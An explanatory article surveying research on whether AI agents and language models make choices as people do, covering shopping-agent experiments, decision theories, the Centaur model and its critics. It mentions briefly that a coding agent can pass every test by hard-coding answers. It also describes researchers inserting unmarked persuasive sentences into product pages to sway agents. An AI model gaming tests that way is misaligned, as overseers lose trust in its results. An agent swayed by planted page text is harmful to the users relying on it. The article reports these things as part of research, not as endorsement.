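# Do AI agents make decisions the way people do?

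## What it means to decide as a person does

An AI agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it observe an environment, use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. People now give agents work that involves choices, such as which headphones to buy, which figures to leave out of an analysis or which file to change.

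Researchers disagree about whether agents make choices the way people do, and the answer matters in practice. Someone who delegates a purchase to an agent has to predict what it will do, and the natural way to do that is to imagine a competent human assistant. Social scientists who use language models in place of human participants rely even more on the models resembling people.

### The agent loop

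Agents work in a cycle, described in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models. The model receives a request and a description of the tools it may use. It responds with text, a request to use a tool, or both. If it requests a tool, a program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model responds again. The cycle ends when a response requests no tool. The program around the model is called the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists its parts as the loop, the tools, the management of what text the model receives, and the guardrails.

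*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes the text that passed through one such loop as an agent shopped for headphones. The harness gave the agent two open browser tabs and an instruction to put the best product in the shopping cart. It reduced each page to the code for what was visible on the screen, without pictures. The agent started on a Bluetooth headset that cost $38.99 and had a 70% rating from two reviews. In its written reasoning, it listed these facts and planned to compare them with the product in the other tab. It wrote a memory note with the price, the rating, the features and a warning that the headset could not be returned. Then it issued one of nine available commands, to switch tabs. The harness switched tabs and sent back the earlier reasoning, the memory note and the new page, which was for a pair of noise-cancelling headphones.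 The example stops there, but runs in the experiment continued until the agent put something in the cart or had taken ten actions.

The warning about returns was one of ten sentences that the researchers inserted into product pages to test whether they would sway the agent, and nothing on the page marked it as an addition. At each step the model works only from its training and the text the harness supplies. If the harness dropped the memory note, the same model would have to compare two products without the price of one, so an experiment on an agent always tests a model and a harness together. Harnesses also differ in what they let an observer see. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave their shopping agents a single screenshot of eight products and asked for one choice. That design isolates the choice, but it cannot show how an agent gathers information.

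### Same choice, same process, same mechanism

Suppose the agent and a human shopper both buy the noise-cancelling pair. The agent shows outcome resemblance if it makes the same choices as people, or makes them at the same rates over many trials. It shows process resemblance if it also gathers, weighs and revises information as people do. The evidence for this is how its behaviour changes with conditions, such as whether it stops looking once the ratings differ or goes back to the first tab when the prices are close. It shows mechanism resemblance if the computations inside its network correspond to those that produce human choices.

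Two shoppers can buy the same thing every time and still follow different rules. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* (Banavar and Bansak, 2026) describes two such rules. A shopper who follows "take the best" buys the product that is better on the most important attribute, and moves to the next attribute only if there is a tie. A shopper who follows the "weighted additive" rule gives every attribute a weight, adds up the weights of the attributes on which each product is better, and buys the product with the higher total. Suppose headphones A have the better rating, while headphones B cost less and can be returned. The weights below are for rating, price and returns, in that order.

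| Rule | Headphones A | Headphones B | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best, rating first | wins on rating | loses on rating | A |
| Weighted additive, weights 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | A |
| Weighted additive, weights 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | B |

With weights of 4, 2 and 1, rating outweighs the other two attributes combined and price outweighs returns, so the weighted shopper agrees with the take-the-best shopper on every possible pair of products. Their purchases can't distinguish them, but a record of where they looked could. Response times might too, since Banavar and Bansak found shorter ones among people whose choices fitted the simpler rules. Even with weights that allow the two rules to disagree, they often predict the same choice. *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies* reports an experiment in which the weighted rule predicted 80% of people's choices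 and take-the-best 71.4%. Both rules look successful, but they disagreed on only 39% of trials, and on those the weighted rule was right 60% of the time.

Equifinality is behavioural scientists' term for reaching the same result in different ways. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) use the idea to test whether a score is enough to answer a question about strategy. If two agents can earn the same score while differing in some property, the score does not identify that property, and an evaluator also has to look at the agents' actions. In their example, a programming agent can pass every test either by fixing the bug or by hard-coding the answers the tests check for.

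AI agents can match people's scores on a task while working through it differently. In *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and to agents built on three 2025 models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell people from agents on those 13 tasks. Using scores alone, it ranked a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using features of the process, such as how often a participant repeats a choice that was just rewarded, it did so 88% of the time.

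This result calls for caution because three of the four authors work at Proof of Human, a human-verification company, and because some of the difference may come from the harness, which gave the agents still screenshots and turned their written commands into clicks. The same experiments also show that developers can train process features into a model. After Rmus and colleagues tuned open models (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3) to match human process features on particular tasks, a classifier labeled 66% of the models' runs as human, compared with 20% on tasks outside that tuning. A match on chosen process measures can therefore be an imitation limited to the tasks used in tuning.

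It is harder still to establish that an agent and a person share a mechanism. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call inferring human-like computation from human-level performance the "ascription fallacy". Their main target is Centaur, a language model trained on ten million human choices, but their argument applies more widely because many internal designs can produce the same outputs, just as birds and aeroplanes both fly. They add that a full structural copy of a person is not feasible, so anyone who claims a shared mechanism has to say at what level of description the two systems match. For example, a researcher might reasonably ask whether a network computes a value for each option and then compares the values, without expecting it to contain biological neurons.

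### Four theories of human choice

Expected utility is the standard account of how a consistent chooser handles risk. For each option, the chooser multiplies the utility of every possible outcome, u(x), by its probability, p, and adds up the products, then takes the option with the largest sum: EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … If utility grows as the square root of money, a guaranteed $50 has a utility of about 7.1, while a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The chooser therefore takes the guaranteed $50, although both options pay $50 on average. *Decision, Inference, and Information* notes that the framework assumes complete information and unlimited capacity to compute.

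Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people depart from that account. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they give losses more weight. *QALYs without bias?*, a study of how to value states of health, measured a median loss aversion of 2, meaning that a loss counts about twice as much as an equal gain. Someone with that loss aversion turns down a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100, although the bet gains $25 on average. People also distort probabilities. A common formula replaces a probability p with w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), where a γ below 1 inflates small chances and shrinks large ones. With the study's median γ for losses, 0.84, a 10% chance counts as about 13.5% and a 90% chance as about 85%.

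Heuristics are simple rules that ignore some of the available information. One is take-the-best, and another is tallying, in which the chooser counts the attributes in each option's favour without weighting them. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1955 for theories of choice that fit the information and computing capacity people actually have. Banavar and Bansak asked people to choose between pairs of immigrants, election candidates and climate policies. Their model classed 45% to 54% of people as using take-the-best, depending on the design, and 30% to 40% as using the weighted additive rule. Most people changed rules from one topic to another, so deciding "as a person does" can mean using any of several procedures, even for the same person.

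*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2019) sets out resource rationality, an approach that treats many of these shortcuts as sensible. On this view, a good decision procedure maximises the expected utility of the resulting choice minus the utility lost to thinking. If another half hour of reading reviews would improve a purchase by two dollars' worth, it is better to stop early. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* supports the idea with data from real games, in which players thought longer when they stood to gain more from it. An AI agent has different constraints, such as the price of processing text or a cap on its number of actions, so when it shows a human bias, the human explanation may not apply.

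### Measured against people or against reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) separates the study of how people choose from the study of how they ought to choose, and the theories above serve both purposes. Tests of agents divide in the same way. Some use a human baseline, which is the measured behaviour of people on the same task, and others use a rational benchmark, which is the choice that a stated theory of good decisions recommends. An agent can differ from the human baseline by being more or less rational than people, and a single number for "distance from human" does not show which.

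In shopping experiments by Cherep and colleagues, a higher rating raised the chance of purchase by about 5 percentage points among the 30 people who served as the baseline, too little to distinguish from no effect. For an agent built on GPT-5, the increase was 62 points. People in the study did not behave this way, but a buyer with no other information could defend relying on ratings that much. An agent built on the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano favoured whichever product it had viewed first by 89 points, compared with 4 for people. Viewing order has no bearing on the quality of headphones, so this agent neither chose as people did nor had a defensible reason for its choice.

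Some tests use only one of these benchmarks. Allouah and colleagues showed agents sets of identical products in which one cost 1% less. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper one more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time; newer models, including some from 2025, did better but still made mistakes. These choices fail the rational benchmark, but the test had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether shoppers would overlook a 1% discount just as often. By contrast, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports on language models whose choices were consistent with maximising a utility but whose sensitivity to product features was unlike people's.

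### What each method can establish

In a controlled choice experiment, researchers change one thing and observe whether the choice changes. Cherep and colleagues' software intercepts a web page and alters a price or a sentence before the agent receives it, so if purchases differ between otherwise identical pages, the alteration is the cause. Such an experiment shows which changes affect the agent's choices, but not how the agent gets from the page to the purchase.

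Fitted cognitive models assume a process and estimate its quantities from the choices. The model that Allouah and colleagues fitted is close to one. It gives each product a utility U, a weighted sum of its price, rating, reviews, labels and position on the page, and sets the probability of purchase at exp(U) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all eight products. By these estimates, moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen over an unmoved rival by about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. A good fit does not prove that the agent computes a weighted sum, because a weighted sum can also fit choices made by take-the-best.

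Psychologists also collect think-aloud records, in which participants say what they are considering as they work. Many agents produce something similar because they use reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering or acting. These records are useful for generating hypotheses but weaker as proof. Cherep and colleagues found that the attributes their agents mentioned matched those that influenced the agents' choices, but warned that the written reasoning may not reflect how the agents decided. People's accounts of their own decisions are not reliable either. In Banavar and Bansak's data, participants' ratings of how much each attribute mattered lacked the sharp divisions that appeared in their choices.

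Researchers can look inside a network in two ways. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information, such as which product is cheaper, from the network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the information is present, though the network may not use it. A causal intervention alters that activity, or edits the written reasoning, and checks whether the choice changes. Such interventions provide the strongest evidence about mechanism, but only for the network and task tested. Claiming that people share the mechanism requires comparable evidence about people. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that a correlation between patterns of activity in a network and in a brain is not enough, because both may simply reflect the structure of the same task.

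### Contamination and the narrow spread of answers

Language models train on textbooks and web pages that reprint the classic experiments on human choice, often with the answers people gave. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains a test or close copies of it. It is a particular threat to comparisons with people, because a model can reproduce a famous bias from descriptions of it.

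Published findings do not always match how people behave when a study is repeated, which gives researchers one way to notice when an agent is reproducing the literature rather than deciding as people do. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1981 that people would more readily spend 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 item than on a $125 one. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* repeated the question and found that 11% and 7% of participants, respectively, were willing, a difference that chance could explain. An agent that showed the 1981 gap would resemble the literature more than it resembled those participants. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) describes something close to this. GPT agents instructed to act with a bias showed a strong one in an investment task where the human experiment had found none. With more neutral instructions,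 the agents no longer showed biases that were absent in the human results.

Changing the wording and numbers in a question protects against memorised answers, but it protects less against a model that has learned the general idea of loss aversion and applies it to a new gamble. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), which deals with psychiatric states, makes the more general point that no one has yet specified what evidence would distinguish a human-like process in a machine from text about that process.

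The other threat is statistical, because a thousand runs of one model are closer to one person answering a thousand times than to a thousand people. Experimenters often narrow the spread further by turning down the setting that controls how much a model's output varies. Human answers vary widely. In the health study, loss aversion ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 among the middle half of participants, and 13% weighed gains more heavily than losses. An agent could match the median of 2 without reproducing any of that variety. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, the agents' purchases in some categories were concentrated on a few products, and two brands of stapler never sold. The favourites also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Preferences can also change between versions of the same model.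 When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent switched from preferring products in the bottom row to preferring those in the top row.

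## Centaur, a language model trained on ten million human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur on more than ten million decisions from psychology experiments, as they describe in their *Nature* paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Most language models instead learn about human choices from text that describes them.

Centaur's only task is to predict what a participant in an experiment will choose next. It has no tools and pursues no goal, so it is not an agent. It is still relevant to the question about agents because it is a favourable case for finding a resemblance to people. If training a model to match people's choices also made it decide the way they do, the effect should appear in Centaur.

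### How the researchers built it

The training data, called Psych-101, cover 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Binz and colleagues transcribed each experiment into plain English, with one document for everything a participant read, saw, chose and received during a session. In one experiment, the instructions describe a hunt for treasure on two alien planets. For each round, the transcript lists the two spaceships on offer, the key the participant pressed, the planet the ship reached, the alien the participant traded with, and whether the trade brought treasure or junk. Many of the other experiments are "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The rest include tests of memory, category learning and choices between gambles.

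The researchers then took Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on specialised material. They froze its 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's output, and added small trainable matrices, called adapters, to its layers. A layer that had turned its input X into XW now produced XW + αXL₁L₂, where α is a scaling constant, W stayed fixed and only the narrow matrices L₁ and L₂ could change. The adapters had 0.15% as many parameters as the original model.

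At each choice in a transcript, the model assigned a probability to every possible continuation. Training adjusted the adapters to raise the probability of the key the participant had pressed. Mistakes in predicting the instructions or the outcomes did not affect training. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

### How the score works

The researchers scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. They averaged these scores over all choices, and lower is better. A probability of 0.7 scores 0.36, while 0.05 scores 3.0, so the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Guessing scores 0.69 when there are two options and 1.39 when there are four. Because the score for guessing depends on the number of options, the scores are useful for comparing models on the same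 choices but not for judging whether one experiment was easier to predict than another.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 established cognitive and statistical models, including a version of prospect theory and several formulas for learning from reward. They also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data.

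| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 means giving the observed choice a probability of about 64%, while 0.56 means about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. But the comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, whereas here each model used one set of values for all participants. Centaur could learn a participant's habits from earlier in the transcript.

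### How far the predictions generalise

The new story replaced the spaceships with magic carpets that flew to mountains inhabited by genies, but left the task's structure unchanged. Adding a third slot machine did change the structure, although Psych-101 already included games with four or more machines. The cognitive model for that test used values the researchers had fitted to a two-machine game, and it scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 for guessing among three options. The logical reasoning test departed most from the training data, because the researchers had deliberately excluded such problems. Centaur improved on Llama there too, but there was no cognitive model to compare it with.

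Two later studies tested how well training on human choices carries over to new experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), by Centaur's developers, introduced Psych-201, a dataset with 208,021 participants, and tested Centaur on tasks it had not trained on. Centaur predicted choices better than the model it started from by 0.28 standard deviations, a small but consistent gain. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) trained 14 smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the study's reproduction of Centaur. On 18 unfamiliar ones, only three of the 14 beat the best model that had no such training. Much of what fine-tuning adds is therefore knowledge of particular kinds of experiment, and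 predicting choices in other kinds depends more on the size of the underlying model.

### The comparison with brain activity

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's internal activity had become more like a brain's. They took scans of 94 people playing the magic-carpet game or an abstract version of it, and fitted a regression to predict activity in each brain region from each model's internal activity. Centaur gave better predictions than Llama at every layer they examined.

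Centaur predicted activity best in the left motor cortex. Participants pressed the keys with their right hands, so this may simply be because Centaur could predict which key they would press. In a second dataset, of five people reading sentences, fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007, which was not statistically significant at any single layer.

Da Pelo and colleagues obtained similarly high correlations for this game from language models that had no training on Psych-101. Their procedure did not read the models' internal activity, so the study was not a replication, but the result supports their argument that such correlations are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

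### Using Centaur to improve a theory

Centaur's developers also used it to find a better explanation of how people choose. They picked an experiment in which participants chose between two products, each rated positive or negative by four experts whose reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. The researchers gave records of the choices to a version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and asked it to explain them. One suggestion was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this strategy fitted the choices better than take-the-best, tallying or the weighted additive rule.

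The formula still did much worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises both poor fit and extra adjustable quantities, while Centaur scored 72.5 (lower is better). The researchers therefore looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In one of them, the first and fourth experts liked product A, while the second, third and fourth liked product B. More experts liked B, but the participant chose A, which had the support of the most reliable expert.

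The researchers replaced the strict rule with a blend. Each product's score became σ times its take-the-best score plus (1 − σ) times its count of positive ratings, where the take-the-best score gives the four experts weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. In the example:

- Product A scores 1.125σ + 2(1 − σ).
- Product B scores 0.875σ + 3(1 − σ).
- A comes out ahead when σ is above 0.8.

This formula has two adjustable quantities, σ and a noise level, and it scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur. The dataset had fewer than 100 participants, so the formula needs testing on other datasets. But it describes a process that a psychologist can read and try to refute. Centaur helped by showing which choices the earlier formula had missed.

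### Predicting choices without the task

Critics asked whether Centaur uses information about the task at all, since people often repeat their choices and a model can score well by predicting repeats. Suppose someone plays one slot machine for 50 rounds and another for the next 50. A rule that ignores the payouts and always gives a 95% probability to a repeat of the last choice scores 0.05 on 98 rounds and 3.0 on the one switch. Its average is 0.08, which is an excellent score (lower is better).

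Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested this by separating the task description from the earlier choices. In some experiments, Centaur still beat specialised cognitive models when its input described no task. In others, it did worse than those models when the input left out earlier choices. Similarly, in the *Nature* paper's supplementary analyses, Centaur matched the cognitive models but no longer beat them when it had to predict each response without seeing earlier ones in two experiments, one on gambles and one on delayed rewards.

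Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J. A person would have followed that command, but Centaur did not switch to answering J. It still predicted the original choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when given the J command or no instructions, and on two of them when given only the earlier choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not understand instructions.

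The test with the false command is only limited evidence against Centaur, because the rest of the transcript still described each situation and its outcome, and showed that the participant was not pressing J every time. A good predictor of that record should disregard the command. The result does show that Centaur continues a transcript and does not respond like someone who has just received an order. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did best with the original text on all four tasks, so it was using some of what they removed. The developers did not respond when Live Science asked them about the findings.

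The broadest test of the objection comes from Oh and Gobet, who removed parts of the text step by step in 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. If a model's score on two-option choices worsens from 0.45 to 0.50, R is about 0.8, so about 80% of its advantage over guessing remains.

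| What the model could read | Average R |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No task instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with placeholders for what people saw and what resulted | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and earlier choices only | −0.26 |

The models could still predict choices without most of the instructions, as Liu and Ding had found, but not without the details of the options and outcomes. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier rounds. This barely changed the predictions in a task where the rounds were independent, but it did change them in one where each offer depended on the previous answer.

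These results make it unlikely that models of this kind only repeat patterns in earlier choices. However, Oh and Gobet tested their own smaller models, not Centaur. The negative R also means that the models did worse than guessing, probably in part because they had never trained on text with the details blanked out. The experiment shows what these models depend on, but a model trained only on sequences of choices might predict better.

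### Letting Centaur play for itself

In all these tests, the model is given the person's actual choices before it predicts the next one, so a mistake in one round does not carry over. A harder test is to let the model make its own choices and respond to their results. The rule that predicts a repeat 95% of the time would fail this test because it would switch machines at random, regardless of the payouts.

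Binz and colleagues ran three tests of this kind. One used the horizon task, in which participants have either one or six free choices between two slot machines, and tend to explore more when they have six. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points against 52.78 for people, and it explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In another test, Centaur predicted players' moves in economic games. It was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% about artificial ones, and people had shown the same pattern. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this meant Centaur had picked up something important about human cognition. The result may also have a simpler explanation, since a model trained on human choices should be better at predicting humans.

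Namazova and colleagues reached a different conclusion. In their first task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the two swapped. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated player who learned from rewards better than Llama did, but when it played for itself, it responded less to the swap than Llama did. In some of the 32 runs it never changed machines, and in others it seemed to choose at random. They also ran the horizon task, where Centaur did not reproduce the difference between one and six remaining choices. In a card-sorting test where the correct rule changes without warning, Centaur was more likely than people both to stick with an old rule and to abandon a correct one.

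The player in the first task was a formula, so that result is not a direct comparison with people. The disagreement about the horizon task is more informative. The two teams examined different features of the same behaviour, and a player can earn a human-like total without adjusting to the number of choices left. Psychologists designed the task to measure that adjustment, which comes closer than the total to showing whether a player's decision process resembles a person's.

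### Memory and reaction times

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur's developers never tested it severely, and that it behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025), a news story in *Science*, reports two of their examples. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, when people commonly manage about seven, and the critics could prompt it to respond in one millisecond.

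The memory result is the stronger of the two. According to Peters (2025), in *Large-scale models*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, Centaur predicted human responses well on the list lengths in its training data. But it could retain lists of up to 64 items perfectly, and it either kept a whole list or lost all of it, whereas people tend to lose only some of the items. The network's design explains the difference, because the digits remain in the text that Centaur reads and it can look back at all of them. It had learned how often people make mistakes on lists of familiar lengths, but it didn't have the memory limit that causes those mistakes.

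Centaur presumably wrote the millisecond figure as text, since a network of this size takes longer than that to produce a word. The figure shows that Centaur will accept an absurd premise, but not how long it takes to decide. People respond more slowly when they are less certain, and the developers found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice tracked people's actual response times more closely than Llama's or the cognitive models' did. This is further evidence that Centaur's probabilities are accurate. It doesn't show that Centaur deliberates for longer over hard choices, because the model passes every choice through the same fixed set of layers.

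### Predicting one person across tasks

Psych-101 does not link a person's choices across experiments, so Centaur could not learn whether someone who explores a lot in a slot-machine game also takes risks with gambles. Describing the person in the text does not make up for this, because adding details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results hardly changed the predictions of individual choices in a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues.

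Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected the missing data by having about 600 people each complete up to six of 12 tasks. The tasks covered slot machines, risk and delay, learning categories and quantities, and social decisions such as how to divide money. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, first on Psych-101 and then on the new data. The resulting model, Cross-Centaur, predicts what a person will do in one task from a description of that task and the person's choices in another.

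To check that the model was using information about the individual, the researchers replaced the person's record with a stranger's or removed it. On choices about risk and delay, the model scored 0.790 with the person's own record, 0.858 with a stranger's and 0.889 with none (lower is better), so most of the benefit came from information specific to that person. On the category and quantity tasks, the scores were 0.780, 0.786 and 0.804, so most of the benefit came from having any person's record.

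Cross-Centaur also beat a model that the paper calls Centaur, which was Qwen3-8B trained on Psych-101, not the original 70-billion-parameter system. When the researchers withheld a task entirely from training, Cross-Centaur beat that model in nine of 12 cases, by less than 0.01 in seven of those nine, and did worse in the other three. In one slot-machine task, its predictions varied less from person to person than people's results did. Some individual tendencies carry over from one task to another, and a model can learn to use them, but so far mainly between tasks it has trained on.

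### Prediction without explanation

Bowers and colleagues have a more basic objection. Even if Centaur passed every test, its predictions might not explain how people make choices, which is what psychologists want to know.

Da Pelo and colleagues applied the objection to the spaceship game. On the standard account, people update their estimate of an option's value after each reward, plan by combining the odds of reaching each planet with what they expect to find there, and hold only three or four items in working memory. Centaur's parameters do not change during a game, and its memory has no comparable limit. They also did not credit Centaur with planning, because nothing in its design explicitly represents the odds. That judgement is less certain, because a network can learn to represent something its designers didn't build in. Researchers would have to examine Centaur's internal activity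 to find out whether it represents the odds, as others have begun to do with agents.

Oh and Gobet, whose experiments are the best defence of such models, agree that the models are not theories of cognition. They recommend using the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists can see how much their own theories leave out. The expert-ratings study worked this way. The *Nature* paper left it to future research to turn Centaur into a unified theory.

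Accurate prediction therefore narrows down the possible processes. If a model's predictions become much less accurate without the options and outcomes, it must be using information that people also had. It could still use that information differently from people, and Centaur's memory and its behaviour when playing alone are evidence that it does.

Centaur's successes may also not extend to commercial agents. Developers build those agents on models that have gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason towards correct answers. In their 2026 study, Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models from three open families worse at predicting human choices. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the versions without post-training got better at predicting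 people.

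## Choosing between standard and premium products

Centaur predicted people's choices without sharing some of the limits behind them. A similar gap appears in models that nobody tuned to imitate people. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (September 2026), by Johnathan Sun, Andrei Shleifer and Yonatan Belinkov, examines purchases in which people lean towards the better product when the setting suggests a treat and towards the cheaper one when it suggests a necessity. It tests whether language models make the same switch, and whether the models do so by changing how much weight they give to price and quality.

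The models answered one question at a time without tools, so they were not agents. The experiment covers the moment when an agent has gathered its options and has to pick one.

### How a setting directs attention

The theory being tested comes from *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026). Shleifer is an author of both papers. In this theory, a shopper first works out what kind of decision they face by comparing the present setting with categories of past decisions. Jam in a supermarket aisle resembles past occasions of buying staples, while the same jam on a wooden tasting board resembles past occasions of enjoying food. The category then determines how much attention the shopper gives to price and to quality, while their tastes, income and information stay the same.

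The theory gives familiar categories an advantage because it multiplies a setting's similarity to each category by how often and how recently the shopper has used that category. Suppose settings run from 0, a supermarket, to 1, the shopper's own kitchen. If buying and enjoying are equally familiar, the simplest version of the theory switches from buying to enjoying at 0.5. If buying is 10% more familiar, the switch comes only at 0.85. In the theory, this is why someone who grew up poor may keep watching prices after their income rises.

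Sun and colleagues write the value of a product as u = α_Q·q − α_P·p, where q is quality, p is price and the α weights represent attention. Suppose α_P is 1, a standard jar of jam costs $4 and has a quality of 40, and a premium jar costs $8 and has a quality of 70.

| Weight on quality | Standard jar | Premium jar | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_Q = 0.2 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 14 − 8 = 6 | premium |
| α_Q = 0.1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 7 − 8 = −1 | standard |

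Dividing α_Q by α_P gives the amount the shopper would pay for one more point of quality. At 20 cents a point, the premium jar's 30 extra points are worth $6, more than the $4 price difference. At 10 cents a point, they are worth only $3.

In the version by Bordalo and colleagues, a change of category changes the weights on both quality, q, and price, p. A shopper buying a staple values the jam at αq − ηp, while one looking forward to eating it values it at q − αηp. Here η is the value of money, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the shopper's reduced attention to the neglected feature. Switching from the first valuation to the second multiplies what the shopper would pay for quality by 1/α², so an α of about 0.7 doubles it, as in the example.

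### Separating a change of weights from a simple bonus

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, to invent 100 products, each in five versions of increasing price and described quality. They left out brand names and kept the descriptions about equally long. They paired each version with the next one up and used both orders of each pair, which gave 800 choices. One choice was between a $29.99 graphite fishing reel and a $69.99 aluminium one.

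Each choice appeared once with a plain statement that the shopper needed the product, and ten more times with a sentence of context. Those ten sentences formed five pairs, which for a chef's knife were roughly as follows.

| Cue | Treat version | Necessity version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | curious, considering an upgrade | replacing a worn knife without overpaying |
| Shop | specialist page with staff picks | marketplace page sorted by price |
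| Payment | birthday gift card | ordinary bank account |
| Justification | reward after a demanding project | no special reason for a treat |
| Focus | how the knife will be to use | completing the purchase and comparing trade-offs |

These 8,800 questions show whether a cue changes purchases, but not why. Take the jam shopper with weights of 0.1 and 1, who values the standard jar at 0 and the premium jar at −1. A treat cue could double the weight on quality, as the theory predicts, or it could add 2 points to anything premium without changing either weight. The shopper buys the premium jar in both cases. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart only by changing the price or quality, because new weights alter how the shopper reacts to that change and a fixed bonus doesn't.

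Purchase rates also have a ceiling, so sales messages with similar rates can differ in strength. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), which used GPT-4o from 2024 as its reference model, found six messages that each got a product chosen at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. The price rise needed to cancel a message's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

Sun and colleagues therefore repeated their questions with the premium product's price multiplied by ten factors between 1 and 2, which added 88,000 questions, and with five variations in its described quality, which added 44,000. The total was about 140,000. For each model and each sweep, they fitted this equation:

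ℓ = β_H·Hed + β_R·log r + β_HR·(Hed × log r) + controls

ℓ measures how strongly a model favours the premium product, based on the scores its network gives the two possible answers. Hed is 1 after a treat cue and 0 after a necessity cue, and r is the price multiplier or the ratio of the two quality scores. The controls cover the product pair, the type of cue and the order of the options. β_R is the model's sensitivity after a necessity cue, and β_H measures a general shift like the bonus in the jam example.

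The test depends on the interaction term, β_HR, which is the change in sensitivity when a treat cue replaces a necessity cue. If β_R is −2 in the price sweep and β_HR is 0.5, doubling the premium price lowers ℓ by 1.39 after a necessity cue but by 1.04 after a treat cue. The theory predicts a positive β_HR in both sweeps, because a treat cue should weaken the negative effect of price and strengthen the positive effect of quality.

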